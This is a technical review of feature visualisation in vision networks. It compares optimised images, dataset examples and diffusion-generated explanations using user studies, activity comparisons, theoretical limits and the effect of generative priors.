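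The gain of 7 points from optimised images is about one more correct answer in 18 questions. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which it covered the less varied area. When three of the paper's authors applied the main-object rule, their majority vote was right 70% of the time. This was higher than the score of any group that saw explanatory images, although a vote among three people has an advantage over one person's answers.

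Participants do not seem to have been careless. The two first authors, who designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, because the task should have favoured optimised images. However, the square covered about 16% of the picture (it was 90 pixels wide on a photograph of about 224 pixels). In a close-up of a dog, it could hide the nose and eyes together, and the task would then not distinguish someone who had correctly identified the nose from someone who thought the unit detected faces. The uncertainty of 3 to 5 points also means that either kind of image could have a small advantage.

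### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used only InceptionV1, the network the recipe was originally tuned for. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reused the task that involved two different photographs and tested nine networks. It covered 84 randomly chosen units from each network, with answers from 30 people per unit.

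People were right about 80% of the time with dataset examples, and this varied little between networks. They did worse with optimised images on all seven networks for which the study included such images. They also did worse with optimised images on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although these images helped them significantly more than an ordinary ResNet-50's did.

Zimmermann and colleagues left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because the standard method did not produce coherent pictures. An adapted method did, but only by adding so much noise that they considered it effectively a random search.

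People also seemed unable to tell when an optimised image had misled them. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network when people saw dataset examples, but for two networks at most when they saw optimised images.

The test photographs so far came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues had chosen them to find out how well people could do at best. For two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, the 2023 study also used less extreme photographs, beginning with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images, and it also fell sharply with dataset examples.

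A response at the 99th percentile is still strong. In a set of 1.28 million photographs, the size of the ImageNet training set, about 13,000 would activate the unit more. People who had seen only the most extreme images, whether optimised or real, therefore knew little about how the unit responds to the other 99% of photographs.

The less extreme photographs may activate a unit for different reasons, which the explanatory images never showed. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But a unit that responds strongly to snouts and moderately to car fronts can also have a smooth distribution if the two ranges overlap. If the reasons do differ, the explanations are still inadequate, because they failed to show part of what the unit responds to.

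### Do the tasks favour dataset examples?

When the test images are photographs, people can match them to dataset examples by their general appearance. Someone who has seen nine dogs on lawns will choose a tenth dog on a lawn without knowing whether the unit responds to the nose or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply to this objection that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images. They are right that a useful explanation should help with photographs, but a high score doesn't prove that people have identified what drives the unit.

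The results with covered photographs suggest that the objection is at least partly correct. The two copies show the same scene, so general resemblance does not help people choose between them, and dataset examples lost their advantage. But people were probably not just matching categories, because in the 2021 study the dataset examples rarely had the same ImageNet label as the test photograph.

The prediction task in *Feature Accentuation* controls for resemblance in another way. A program chose a wrong answer that did not activate the unit at all but produced activity in the layer as similar as possible to that of the image being explained. It then looked for a right answer with almost the same similarity. Seeing a dataset example raised accuracy by less than 6 points. The test included no ordinary optimised images, but it shows that a dataset example may help people little when they can't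 rely on resemblance. The gain is not directly comparable with those in the earlier studies, because people saw one dataset example here instead of nine.

The low images are also a problem because they let people find the answer by elimination. If all the low images show maize and one of the test photographs does too, the other is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues showed this with two networks from the 2023 study. They kept the photographs with the lowest activations but replaced the dataset examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (51.3% to 55.9%).

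The 2023 study did not test people without explanatory images, so these are the best available estimates of what people could achieve without useful dataset examples. The study reported higher accuracy for the ResNet-50 (83%) than for the transformer (80%), but the gain over the control is larger for the transformer, at about 26 points compared with 23.

Elimination may also be easier with photographs than with optimised images, which would exaggerate the lead of dataset examples. But it can't explain the whole lead, because people still did better with dataset examples, by 73% to 64%, when Borowski and colleagues showed them one high image and no low ones.

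### Was the recipe to blame?

The optimised images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments activated the units about ten times as strongly as the dataset examples did. Such extreme images may exaggerate patterns that matter little in photographs. But when Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation once the activation matched that of the dataset examples, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so matching the activation this way would probably not have helped people predict the units' responses.

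They also used the original settings for every layer, along with the term that rewards differences between images of one unit, which can add unrelated things to the images. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning the optimisation for each unit. It ran the optimisation for at least 2,500 steps and gave the variety term the largest weight that still let the images activate the unit as much as the best photographs. Dataset examples still helped people more than optimised images did, so poor settings for individual networks are unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

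Tuning could not show whether a different method would do better. In Fel and colleagues' test with covered photographs, MACO's images helped people significantly and the older recipe's did not, so the older recipe's poor results do not apply to optimised images in general. But the test included only class outputs, and no group saw dataset examples.

Görgün and colleagues did not report a score for dataset examples in their study of VITAL either. This omission matters because VITAL builds its images of internal units from dataset examples, and people might do just as well with the original photographs.

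Colin and colleagues used MACO images in their 2026 experiments, but showed each one together with nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature was active. We therefore can't determine from their results how much the MACO image contributed.

Both kinds of image may also have helped less because the three studies mostly explained single channels, many of which may be polysemantic. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating the MACO experiment with directions in a layer's activity instead of individual neurons.

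A brief search found no study that showed people diffusion-generated images and asked them to predict a unit's responses. Diffusion images might do well in a choice between two different photographs simply because they look like photographs. Partly covered photographs would be a better test, since general resemblance gives no advantage there. Including a comparison group that sees dataset examples would show whether generating new images is worth the effort.

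## Can an optimised image misrepresent a unit?

An optimised image may activate a unit through different earlier units than photographs do. For example, a texture might activate a snout unit without activating the nostril and fur units that respond to a real snout. The image may also be correct but incomplete, showing only noses when the unit also responds to car fronts.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

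*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether optimised images and photographs produce similar activity inside InceptionV1. It used class outputs because training fixes what each one stands for. If an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws.

Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They ran these images through the network, along with a set of ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Each layer produces a list of activations for each image (802,816 numbers in the largest layer). To compare two images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists from the same layer. The correlation is 1 if both lists rank the activations in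 the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Comparing all the photographs in all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used only the ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs.

Even photographs of unrelated things have some activity in common, so the correlations need a reference point. For a given layer, let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{opt}}$ that between photographs and the optimised images of their class. The score for the layer is

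$$\frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means optimised images of cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means the optimised images resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizzas do.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted differences in early layers, since an optimised image can have odd colours and still show the right object. But the scores were still low in the middle of the network, and the researchers concluded that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

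They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would score this low, using photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes on which ordinary networks are somewhat less accurate, and from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although optimised images may be much less familiar to the network than either collection. A more direct control would have compared unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones, such as drawings of cats with photographs of cats.

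### Does similar activity mean the same route?

The correlation covers all activity in a layer, including activity unrelated to the class. Photographs of cats often contain sofas, which activate units for cushions. An optimised image without a sofa therefore loses some similarity, even if the network recognises the cat in the usual way. Counting only the activity that contributes to the class output would be more informative. Görgün and colleagues estimate this contribution with relevance scores in VITAL.

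The object's position also matters, because each number in the list belongs to one channel at one place in the image. Photographs tend to show a single object near the centre, while optimised images scatter pieces of it across the frame, so the score can be low even if the same channels respond.

The scores are also unstable in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. If the gap between $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in $r_{\text{opt}}$ moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out only the few layers with a gap below 0.01, and smoothed the results over neighbouring layers.

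These problems make it hard to say how much the routes differ, but they probably do differ. *Feature Accentuation* reports a similar comparison, in which the internal activity of ordinary optimised images again departed from that of photographs. The activity stayed close to that of photographs when the search started from a photograph and included a penalty for moving away from it in an early layer. On average, the resulting images were closer in activity to other photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another, perhaps because the method exaggerates what members of the class have in common. Without the penalty, the activity became more like that of ordinary optimised images. Gradient ascent can therefore produce images with fairly natural internal activity, but the penalty accounts for part of the success here.

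An image could pass this test without being a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A lifelike picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but still suggest that the unit responds to cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs.

### What a maximum says about other images

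Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a viewer could learn from a perfect optimised image, one that reaches the unit's true maximum. In their theoretical argument, the viewer also gets the image with the lowest activation and the exact activations of both, and has to predict the unit's activation on other images.

A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Suppose that images differ only in how much of a snout is visible, from $x = 0$ (none) to $x = 1$ (all of it), and take two units:

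$$s_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 20x - 10 & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\quad s_2(x) = \begin{cases} 20x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 10 & x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

For both units, a complete snout gives the highest activation, 10, and an image without a snout gives the lowest, 0. But half a snout gives 0 for $s_1$ and 10 for $s_2$. A viewer who guesses 5 is wrong by 5 in both cases, and any other guess is wrong by more than 5 for one of the units. (The flat stretches mean that other images share the highest or lowest value, but tilting them very slightly would fix this.)

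A viewer who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any method of prediction and any unit, there is a unit with the same two images and activations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some other image. The viewer cannot even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and for much simpler functions, such as piecewise linear functions that never decrease.

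Knowing how quickly the activation can change would help. Suppose the slope of the snout unit's activation is never more than 10. The activation can then get from 0 at $x = 0$ to 10 at $x = 1$ only by following a straight line, so the viewer can predict every value. If the slope can reach 20, both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are possible again and the guarantee no longer holds. Adversarial examples show that activations in ordinary vision networks can change very quickly. Networks trained to resist such examples should be smoother, which may be one reason optimised images helped people more with a ResNet-50 trained this way.

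A linear unit with more than one input can also be ambiguous. Take two pixels with values from 0 to 1 and the unit

$$s(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + b\,(1 - x_2), \qquad a + b = 10,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The activation is highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, however the total of 10 is divided between $a$ and $b$. If both pixels are white, the activation is 9 for $a = 9$ but only 1 for $a = 1$.

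This ambiguity arises because the range of pixel values is the only limit on the image. With a limit on total contrast instead, the optimised image of a linear unit is a picture of its weights, and a viewer could read off $a$ and $b$. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make linear units predictable. Regularisation can't guarantee this for nonlinear units, because a unit's activation on other images could be lower without changing which image is optimal.

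### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The theorem is not a reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues note that it also extends to dataset examples, since two units can agree on their top ten images and differ on images very close to them. More generally, no finite number of examples determines a function if nothing else is known about it.

The theorem also doesn't show how often optimised images mislead people in practice. It proves that there are units for which a viewer's prediction fails, but training might rarely produce them. In the studies by Borowski and colleagues, participants predicted responses from optimised images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer who is right about one unit would be wrong about another with the same optimised image, and couldn't know in advance which of the two they were looking at. This is true if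 the viewer has only the image, but they can usually check by running some photographs through the network.

Geirhos and colleagues leave open how common such units are after training, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead, while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. This is a good reason for outside auditors not to rely on these images. It does not show that optimised images of ordinary networks mislead, because the alteration is deliberate and, as they say, most developers have good intentions. Their direct evidence about ordinary networks is the comparison of activity, which covers ten class outputs of one network and images made with one procedure. Internal units and other networks could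 give different results.

The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. For each unit, they started from its 20 top dataset examples, optimised them further and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. A linear unit's gradient would not change direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the early steps were somewhat easier for people to predict in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker when measured over all 512 steps, and there was none (0.02) with a second measure, how far the optimisation path deviated from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues rightly treat the result as preliminary.

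### One optimised image per facet

An image can activate a unit naturally and still show only part of what the unit responds to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call the different kinds of image that activate one unit its *facets*. For example, a class output for bell peppers should respond to red and green peppers, whether whole or cut open. Nguyen et al. suspected that optimisation starting from noise develops different facets in different parts of the image, which would help to explain the mixed colours and disconnected fragments in many optimised images.

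Their solution is to start a separate search for each facet. For a class output of CaffeNet, it works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers, then place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
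3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs closest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, which gives a blurry image.
5. Optimise each blurry image to activate the class output, with a total variation penalty and jitter.

For an internal neuron, they replace the photographs of the class with the 1,000 that activate the neuron most, out of 50,000.

The results for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", they include rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop. Nguyen and colleagues found several facets for neurons in every layer, with more in later layers.

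The network's top label for two of the "grocery store" images was a different class, "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs of grocery stores, many of which show only rows of fruit. The objective may also have contributed, since maximising one logit does not keep the others low.

This method can find only facets that appear in the photographs, and it always produces ten images, even for a unit with two facets. The main difficulty is that each search starts from a blurry version of the facet it is supposed to reveal. If the final image shows a green pepper, the unit may respond to green peppers, or the search may never have removed the pepper it started with. Comparing the activation before and after optimisation, and between facets, would help to distinguish these explanations. *Feature Visualization* later described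 the approach's success as limited.

### Rewarding differences between images

*Feature Visualization* proposes a simpler method that doesn't need photographs. It optimises several images of a unit together and adds a *diversity term* that penalises similarity between them. With a weight $w$ on this term, the objective for images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\sum_a s(x_a) \;-\; w \sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\langle G_a, G_b\rangle}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}, \qquad (G_a)_{ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p),$$

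where $A_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ when the network processes image $x_a$. The matrix $G_a$, called a Gram matrix, records which channels are active together. It adds up all positions, so moving a nose to another corner does not make an image count as different. The fraction is 1 for two images with the same Gram matrix and 0 for two with no active channels in common.

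The snout unit, for example, has an activation of 14 for the best image of noses and 13 for the best image of car fronts. Without the diversity term, two images of noses total 28 and one image of each totals 27, so the search selects two images of noses. With $w = 1$, the diversity term subtracts 2 from the total for two images of noses, because the sum counts each pair twice, which leaves 26. If noses and car fronts activate entirely different channels, the mixed pair's total stays at 27, so the search selects one image of each.

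A large weight can make the search include an image of something the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose we ask for three images and the unit has only these two facets. With $w = 10$, two images of noses and one of a car front have a total of $41 - 20 = 21$. Replacing one of the nose images with something unrelated that has an activation of 0 raises the total to $14 + 13 + 0 = 27$, so the search would include the unrelated image. This may be how the unrelated eyes that *Feature Visualization* warns about get into some images.

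For unit 97 in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer, the diversity term produced four different curved patterns. For neuron 55 in mixed4e, the polysemantic neuron discussed earlier, it produced cats, foxes and cars. For a unit that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that methods based on clusters of photographs can separate such types more naturally, though they may reveal less about how the network behaves on other kinds of images.

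### A feature that changes with its activation

Showing several images doesn't help much if they all come from the top of the unit's activation range. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS, their diffusion method, to generate images for one DINOv3 feature at increasing activation. At low activation, the images showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no visible ball. As activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and became the most prominent object, while the surroundings varied more.

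EnergyDPS weights natural images by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, which can explain such a shift as $\beta$ grows. Suppose the feature's activation is 4 for an empty court and 16 for a close-up of a ball, and that courts are 100 times as common. The odds of a ball to a court are then $e^{12\beta} : 100$. Balls make up about 10% of these images when $\beta = 0.2$ and about 80% when $\beta = 0.5$. A viewer who sees only the highest-activation images would conclude that the feature detects balls and would not expect it to respond to an empty court.

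This feature may not respond to courts at all. The diffusion model has learned to associate tennis balls with courts, so it may have added a court around a ball too small or blurred to notice. Measuring the feature's activation on photographs of empty courts would show whether it responds to them. Zhou and colleagues present this as one illustrative example, and it doesn't show how common such shifts are.

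If the shift is real, diffusion images with high activations can leave out as much as optimised images do, because the omissions come from selecting for high activation, whatever method produces the image. Dataset examples have the same limitation if they include only the top few photographs, but looking further down the ranking takes almost no extra work.

### Single neurons and SAE features

If a unit has no single clear meaning, changing the method also can't give it one. Zhou and colleagues show a DINOv3 neuron whose top four photographs have little in common. Three methods (a version of MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS) produced images for it that differed greatly from one another, and many were little more than texture.

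In the pilot, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images out of 4 for 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 randomly chosen SAE features. A rating above 2.5 counted as a pass. Since GPT-5.4 gave whole numbers, this meant a 3 ("reasonably visible") or a 4. 28% of the neurons passed, compared with 74% of the features.

A gap of 46 percentage points is too large to be due to chance with 100 units in each group, but it may partly reflect how Zhou and colleagues chose the units. The features have the same average rating, 2.90, as those in their main study, which were selected only from features with high activations. If these are the same features and the neurons did not go through a similar selection, the comparison favours the features. The pilot also had no human raters, unlike the main study.

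The low pass rate for neurons is what one would expect if many of them are polysemantic. All the images in the pilot came from a diffusion model, so using one doesn't remove the problem. SAE features seem to be much better units to explain, but about a quarter of them failed too.

Four images can also pass without showing everything the feature responds to. Four clear pictures of tennis balls would pass easily, even if the feature also responds to empty courts. For a polysemantic neuron, four pictures of different things might fail because they show more of what the neuron responds to.

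## Does a more realistic image explain a unit better?

A realistic image is easier to read, but it usually shows more than the feature the unit responds to, because the generator adds whatever tends to appear with that feature in photographs. Realism therefore helps only if a viewer can tell these additions from what activates the unit.

### The case for natural images

An image that nobody can interpret explains very little, however strongly it activates the unit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give this as the reason for limiting the search to photographs or similar images.

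The other main reason is that the network learned from photographs. Zhou and colleagues argue that showing a feature's effect through natural images therefore loses little information, whereas describing it can lose visual details that are hard to name. They don't measure either loss.

These two reasons support the same choice for photographs, but they can conflict for other kinds of data. Zhou and colleagues mention full-waveform inversion, which reconstructs the structure of the ground from recorded seismic waves. Few people could read the recordings, so they suggest using the reconstructed maps as the reference instead, which puts readability ahead of similarity to the raw data.

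An image can also be readable without being realistic. A frame full of plain stripes doesn't look like a typical photograph, but the stripes are easy to recognise.

### A zebra in place of stripes

Suppose a unit responds only to black and white stripes. An optimised image would probably fill the frame with them. A generator might draw a whole zebra, with legs and a mane, against a background of dry grass. The zebra looks much more realistic, and its stripes activate the unit, but a viewer would reasonably conclude that the unit detects zebras. More samples may not help, since they could all be zebras.

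The zebra comes from the generator's distribution $p$. EnergyDPS aims to sample from $q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$, and the factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ is the same for all images with the same activation, so their proportions depend only on $p$. If 90% of the generator's images with an activation of 12 are zebras, then 90% of the explanatory images with that activation will be zebras, whatever the value of $\beta$.

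Nguyen and colleagues warned in their survey that, with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether something in the image comes from the prior, the network or both. In one of their own examples, they used DGN-AM, their method with a trained generator, on a unit that detects television screens, and concluded from the images that the unit also detects people on television. This may be true, but televisions in photographs often show people, so the generator could have added them.

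In reply to the warning, they say that DGN-AM's generator can also produce unrealistic images, including blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured ones. They trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and DGN-AM's images for this network had the swapped colours. The prior had not forced ordinary colours onto the images, so they reflected what this network had learned.

This is good evidence that a generator can produce something unusual when the network responds more strongly to it. The zebra's legs are a different case because they do not affect the activation. The gradient therefore neither adds nor removes them, and the generator alone determines whether they appear.

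### Changing the generator

The quality scores fell when Zhou and colleagues tested a generator trained only on faces. They concluded that a generated explanation should be understood relative to the chosen prior.

The formula multiplies the generator's probability for an image by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, so an image with probability zero stays at zero, however strongly it would activate the unit. A face generator therefore can't explain a unit for car fronts by drawing a car. For the stripes unit, it might draw face paint or a striped collar.

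But a generator that is a poor choice on its own can still be useful next to a better one. Someone who saw zebras from one generator and striped face paint from another would probably guess that the unit responds to stripes. For the face generator, Zhou and colleagues report only quality scores, not activations or raters' descriptions, so their test shows that the generator affects how good the images look but doesn't show how much it changes what a viewer would conclude about the feature.

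### Adding a text objective

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the generator and added a second objective. They guided EnergyDPS towards images that activate a feature and also match a text, which described a great white shark swimming underwater. The target distribution becomes

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is CLIP's score for how well the image matches the text and $\eta$ is its weight. In four example images, the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. What the images showed changed a great deal. The same thing happened when they replaced the text with a reference picture and rewarded images for matching it pixel by pixel.

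They also derive a lower bound on how far such an objective moves the distribution. Suppose the text scores of the original images are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Raising the average score to $r$ without changing the average activation then requires a KL divergence of at least $(r-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ from the original distribution. If the average rises by three standard deviations, the bound is 4.5, about the same as the divergence from keeping only a particular 1% of the images.

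Zhou and colleagues use these results to argue that adding a class label or text changes what is being explained. They accept that this is appropriate for studying a class, but not for studying an internal feature.

The argument also applies to their own method. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\log q(x) = \log p(x) + \beta s(x) + \eta f(x) + \text{constant},$$

so the natural-image prior enters in the same way as the text objective. If a text about sharks can change the content of an image without changing its activation, so can a generator's preference for zebras. The prior is at least meant to be neutral, whereas the experimenters chose the shark. But $p$ is in practice a model of one particular dataset, so the difference is only one of degree.

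The experiment is also small, and Zhou and colleagues judged the changes by eye. They don't say where in the shark images the feature was active. If it responds to a mesh texture, for instance, every image might contain a patch of mesh in different surroundings. The same texture would then activate the feature in every image, although the images look very different as a whole.

### What a search over prompts leaves out

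Searching for a prompt restricts the images further, because the search can choose only from the set $Q$ of distributions that some prompt produces. At a required average activation $m$, none of them can be closer to natural images than $q_\beta$, the closest distribution overall:

$$\min_{\substack{q \in Q \\ \mathbb E_q[s] \ge m}} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p).$$

Suppose the best distribution for the stripes unit is divided equally among eight kinds of image, such as zebras, awnings and deckchairs, and each kind produces the same average activation. If every prompt produces only one kind, the best prompt misses the other seven. The left side is then larger than the right by $\log 8$, or about 2.1.

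"Best" here means closest to natural images at a given activation, which isn't necessarily most informative. The prompt "a pattern of black and white stripes" might explain the unit better than any other, but its images would score poorly by this standard because they don't look like most photographs.

A more serious failure occurs if no prompt reaches the required activation. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be why DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4 on DINOv3 feature 9863, although they also describe its search as unstable.

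This result could mean either that no sentence describes the feature well or that the search missed one that does. The second explanation is plausible because the feature seems to respond to wing-like shapes, and "a picture of a wing" is an easy prompt to write. Zhou and colleagues could have measured the activation for a few handwritten prompts about wings, butterflies and feathers. If one of these had reached 10, the main problem would be the search rather than an inability to describe the feature in words.

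DiffExplainer activated the same feature strongly, but its generator may add misleading content. Zhou and colleagues observe that, for many features, DiffExplainer's images show different things from the dataset examples and from the images made by MACO and EnergyDPS. We would expect EnergyDPS to agree somewhat with the dataset examples, since both depend on ImageNet. The agreement with MACO's images is stronger evidence because MACO uses no trained generator. However, these comparisons were again made by eye.

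### DEXTER's tests with misleading words and added cues

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER's explanations merely reflect the biases of BERT and Stable Diffusion. They repeated their test on 30 classes, starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier assigned 76.8% of the resulting images to the intended class, compared with 75.4% after an ordinary start. In one ordinary search, for the class "patio", the chosen word changed from "tree" to "window", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

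They conclude that the classifier's influence on the search corrects for biases in the other models. The test shows that the starting word hardly matters. However, BERT and Stable Diffusion were the same in both conditions, so the test can't show how much they contribute to the images. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw tigers in a jungle, the jungle will appear with either starting word, and the images will still count as successes.

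In another test, which addresses the question more directly, they added the most important visual cue from each of DEXTER's written reports to a prompt that named the class. The share of images assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average (95% confidence interval for the gain: 7.4 to 25.2 percentage points). It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For "hockey puck", it went from 0% to 79%.

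The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points. Carnemolla and colleagues treat this as an error by the language model that wrote the report. It could also be an example of the zebra problem, if Stable Diffusion often draws rifles in the hands of people in dark clothes. Either way, the report presented dark clothing as relevant to the class, but it didn't help the classifier recognise rifles.

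These results are for class outputs, the main use of both DEXTER and DiffExplainer. It's therefore unsurprising that DEXTER does worse on a feature in the middle of DINOv3, and one such result is weak evidence of how well it explains class outputs. But this only partly excuses the result, because the DEXTER paper also includes tests on internal neurons.

In that test, 100 people compared generated images with the highlighted parts of real photographs and said what kind of similarity they saw. DEXTER did better on similarities of meaning or context, while DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour. Fewer people saw no similarity with DEXTER's images than with DiffExplainer's. Carnemolla and colleagues note that DiffExplainer's images often lack realism and turn into abstract patterns. But for a unit that responds to stripes, an abstract pattern with the right texture would be more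 accurate than a realistic animal.

### What realism can hide

A prior that strongly favours natural images can suppress unnatural ones that activate the unit more. Suppose plain stripes activate the stripes unit at 20 and zebras at only 12, but zebras are a million times as common in the generator's distribution. The odds of plain stripes to zebras are then $e^{8\beta} : 10^6$, so zebras are more common until $\beta$ exceeds about 1.7.

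The fooling images described earlier are the most extreme case. If a classifier is almost certain that static shows a particular object, someone could exploit that weakness. Optimisation without a regulariser finds such images easily, but a generator of lifelike pictures would be very unlikely to reveal the weakness.

An unnatural result can also show how a network handles ordinary inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a video made to activate an output of a network that recognises activities. The video looked like a set of unrelated frames from a basketball game, which suggested that the network ignores the order of the frames. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network gave them labels similar to those for the originals. A generator trained to produce realistic videos would probably have made the movement smooth and hidden the network's disregard for frame order.

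The test with real videos was essential, because an unnatural pattern that activates a unit may play no part in how it responds to photographs. Another reason for caution is the earlier finding that fine patterns in the gradient are a poor guide to how a network responds to small changes in photographs. How much these patterns matter depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a network can be attacked needs to know about them even if they never occur in photographs, while someone who wants to predict its behaviour on holiday pictures may not.

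### Separating the unit from the prior

A useful check is to explain the same unit with several priors, at similar activations, and look for what the images have in common. For the stripes unit, a general generator might produce zebras, one trained on rooms might produce striped curtains, and one trained on faces might produce face paint. Optimisation without a generator would fill the frame with stripes. All four priors produce stripes, but only one produces a zebra's legs.

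The optimised image is especially useful here because it is not influenced by a generator's learned association between stripes and animals. It has its own distortions, such as excessive smoothness, but they differ from those a trained generator introduces.

The priors have to differ on the detail being checked. Two generators trained on similar photographs may both produce zebras on grassland, so grass in both images would be little evidence that the unit responds to grass. A detail that appears under only one prior may still be something the unit responds to. If a unit responds to both snouts and car fronts, a generator trained only on animals will never show the car fronts.

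Zhou and colleagues already have much of the data for this check in their raters' descriptions of the images, but they compared these descriptions only within each method. Comparing descriptions of the same feature across methods would show how often the choice of prior changes what the feature appears to mean.

The check can also keep the prior fixed and change the unit or the network instead. If grass appears in the images for many unrelated units, it probably comes from the generator. The swapped-colour test used the same idea, since the colours changed along with the network.

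The most direct way to test a specific guess is to edit an image and measure the activation again. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with an image-captioning network. They used DGN-AM to generate images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and removed the bird. The network's caption still included a bird, which is evidence that it had learned to associate branches with birds.

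To test the stripes unit, we could paint over the zebra's stripes in one copy of a photograph and remove its legs in another. If the activation falls from 12 to 0 in the first copy and stays at 12 in the second, the unit responds to the stripes and not to the legs. Editing can introduce unnatural edges that affect the activation, so it's best to repeat the test on several photographs.
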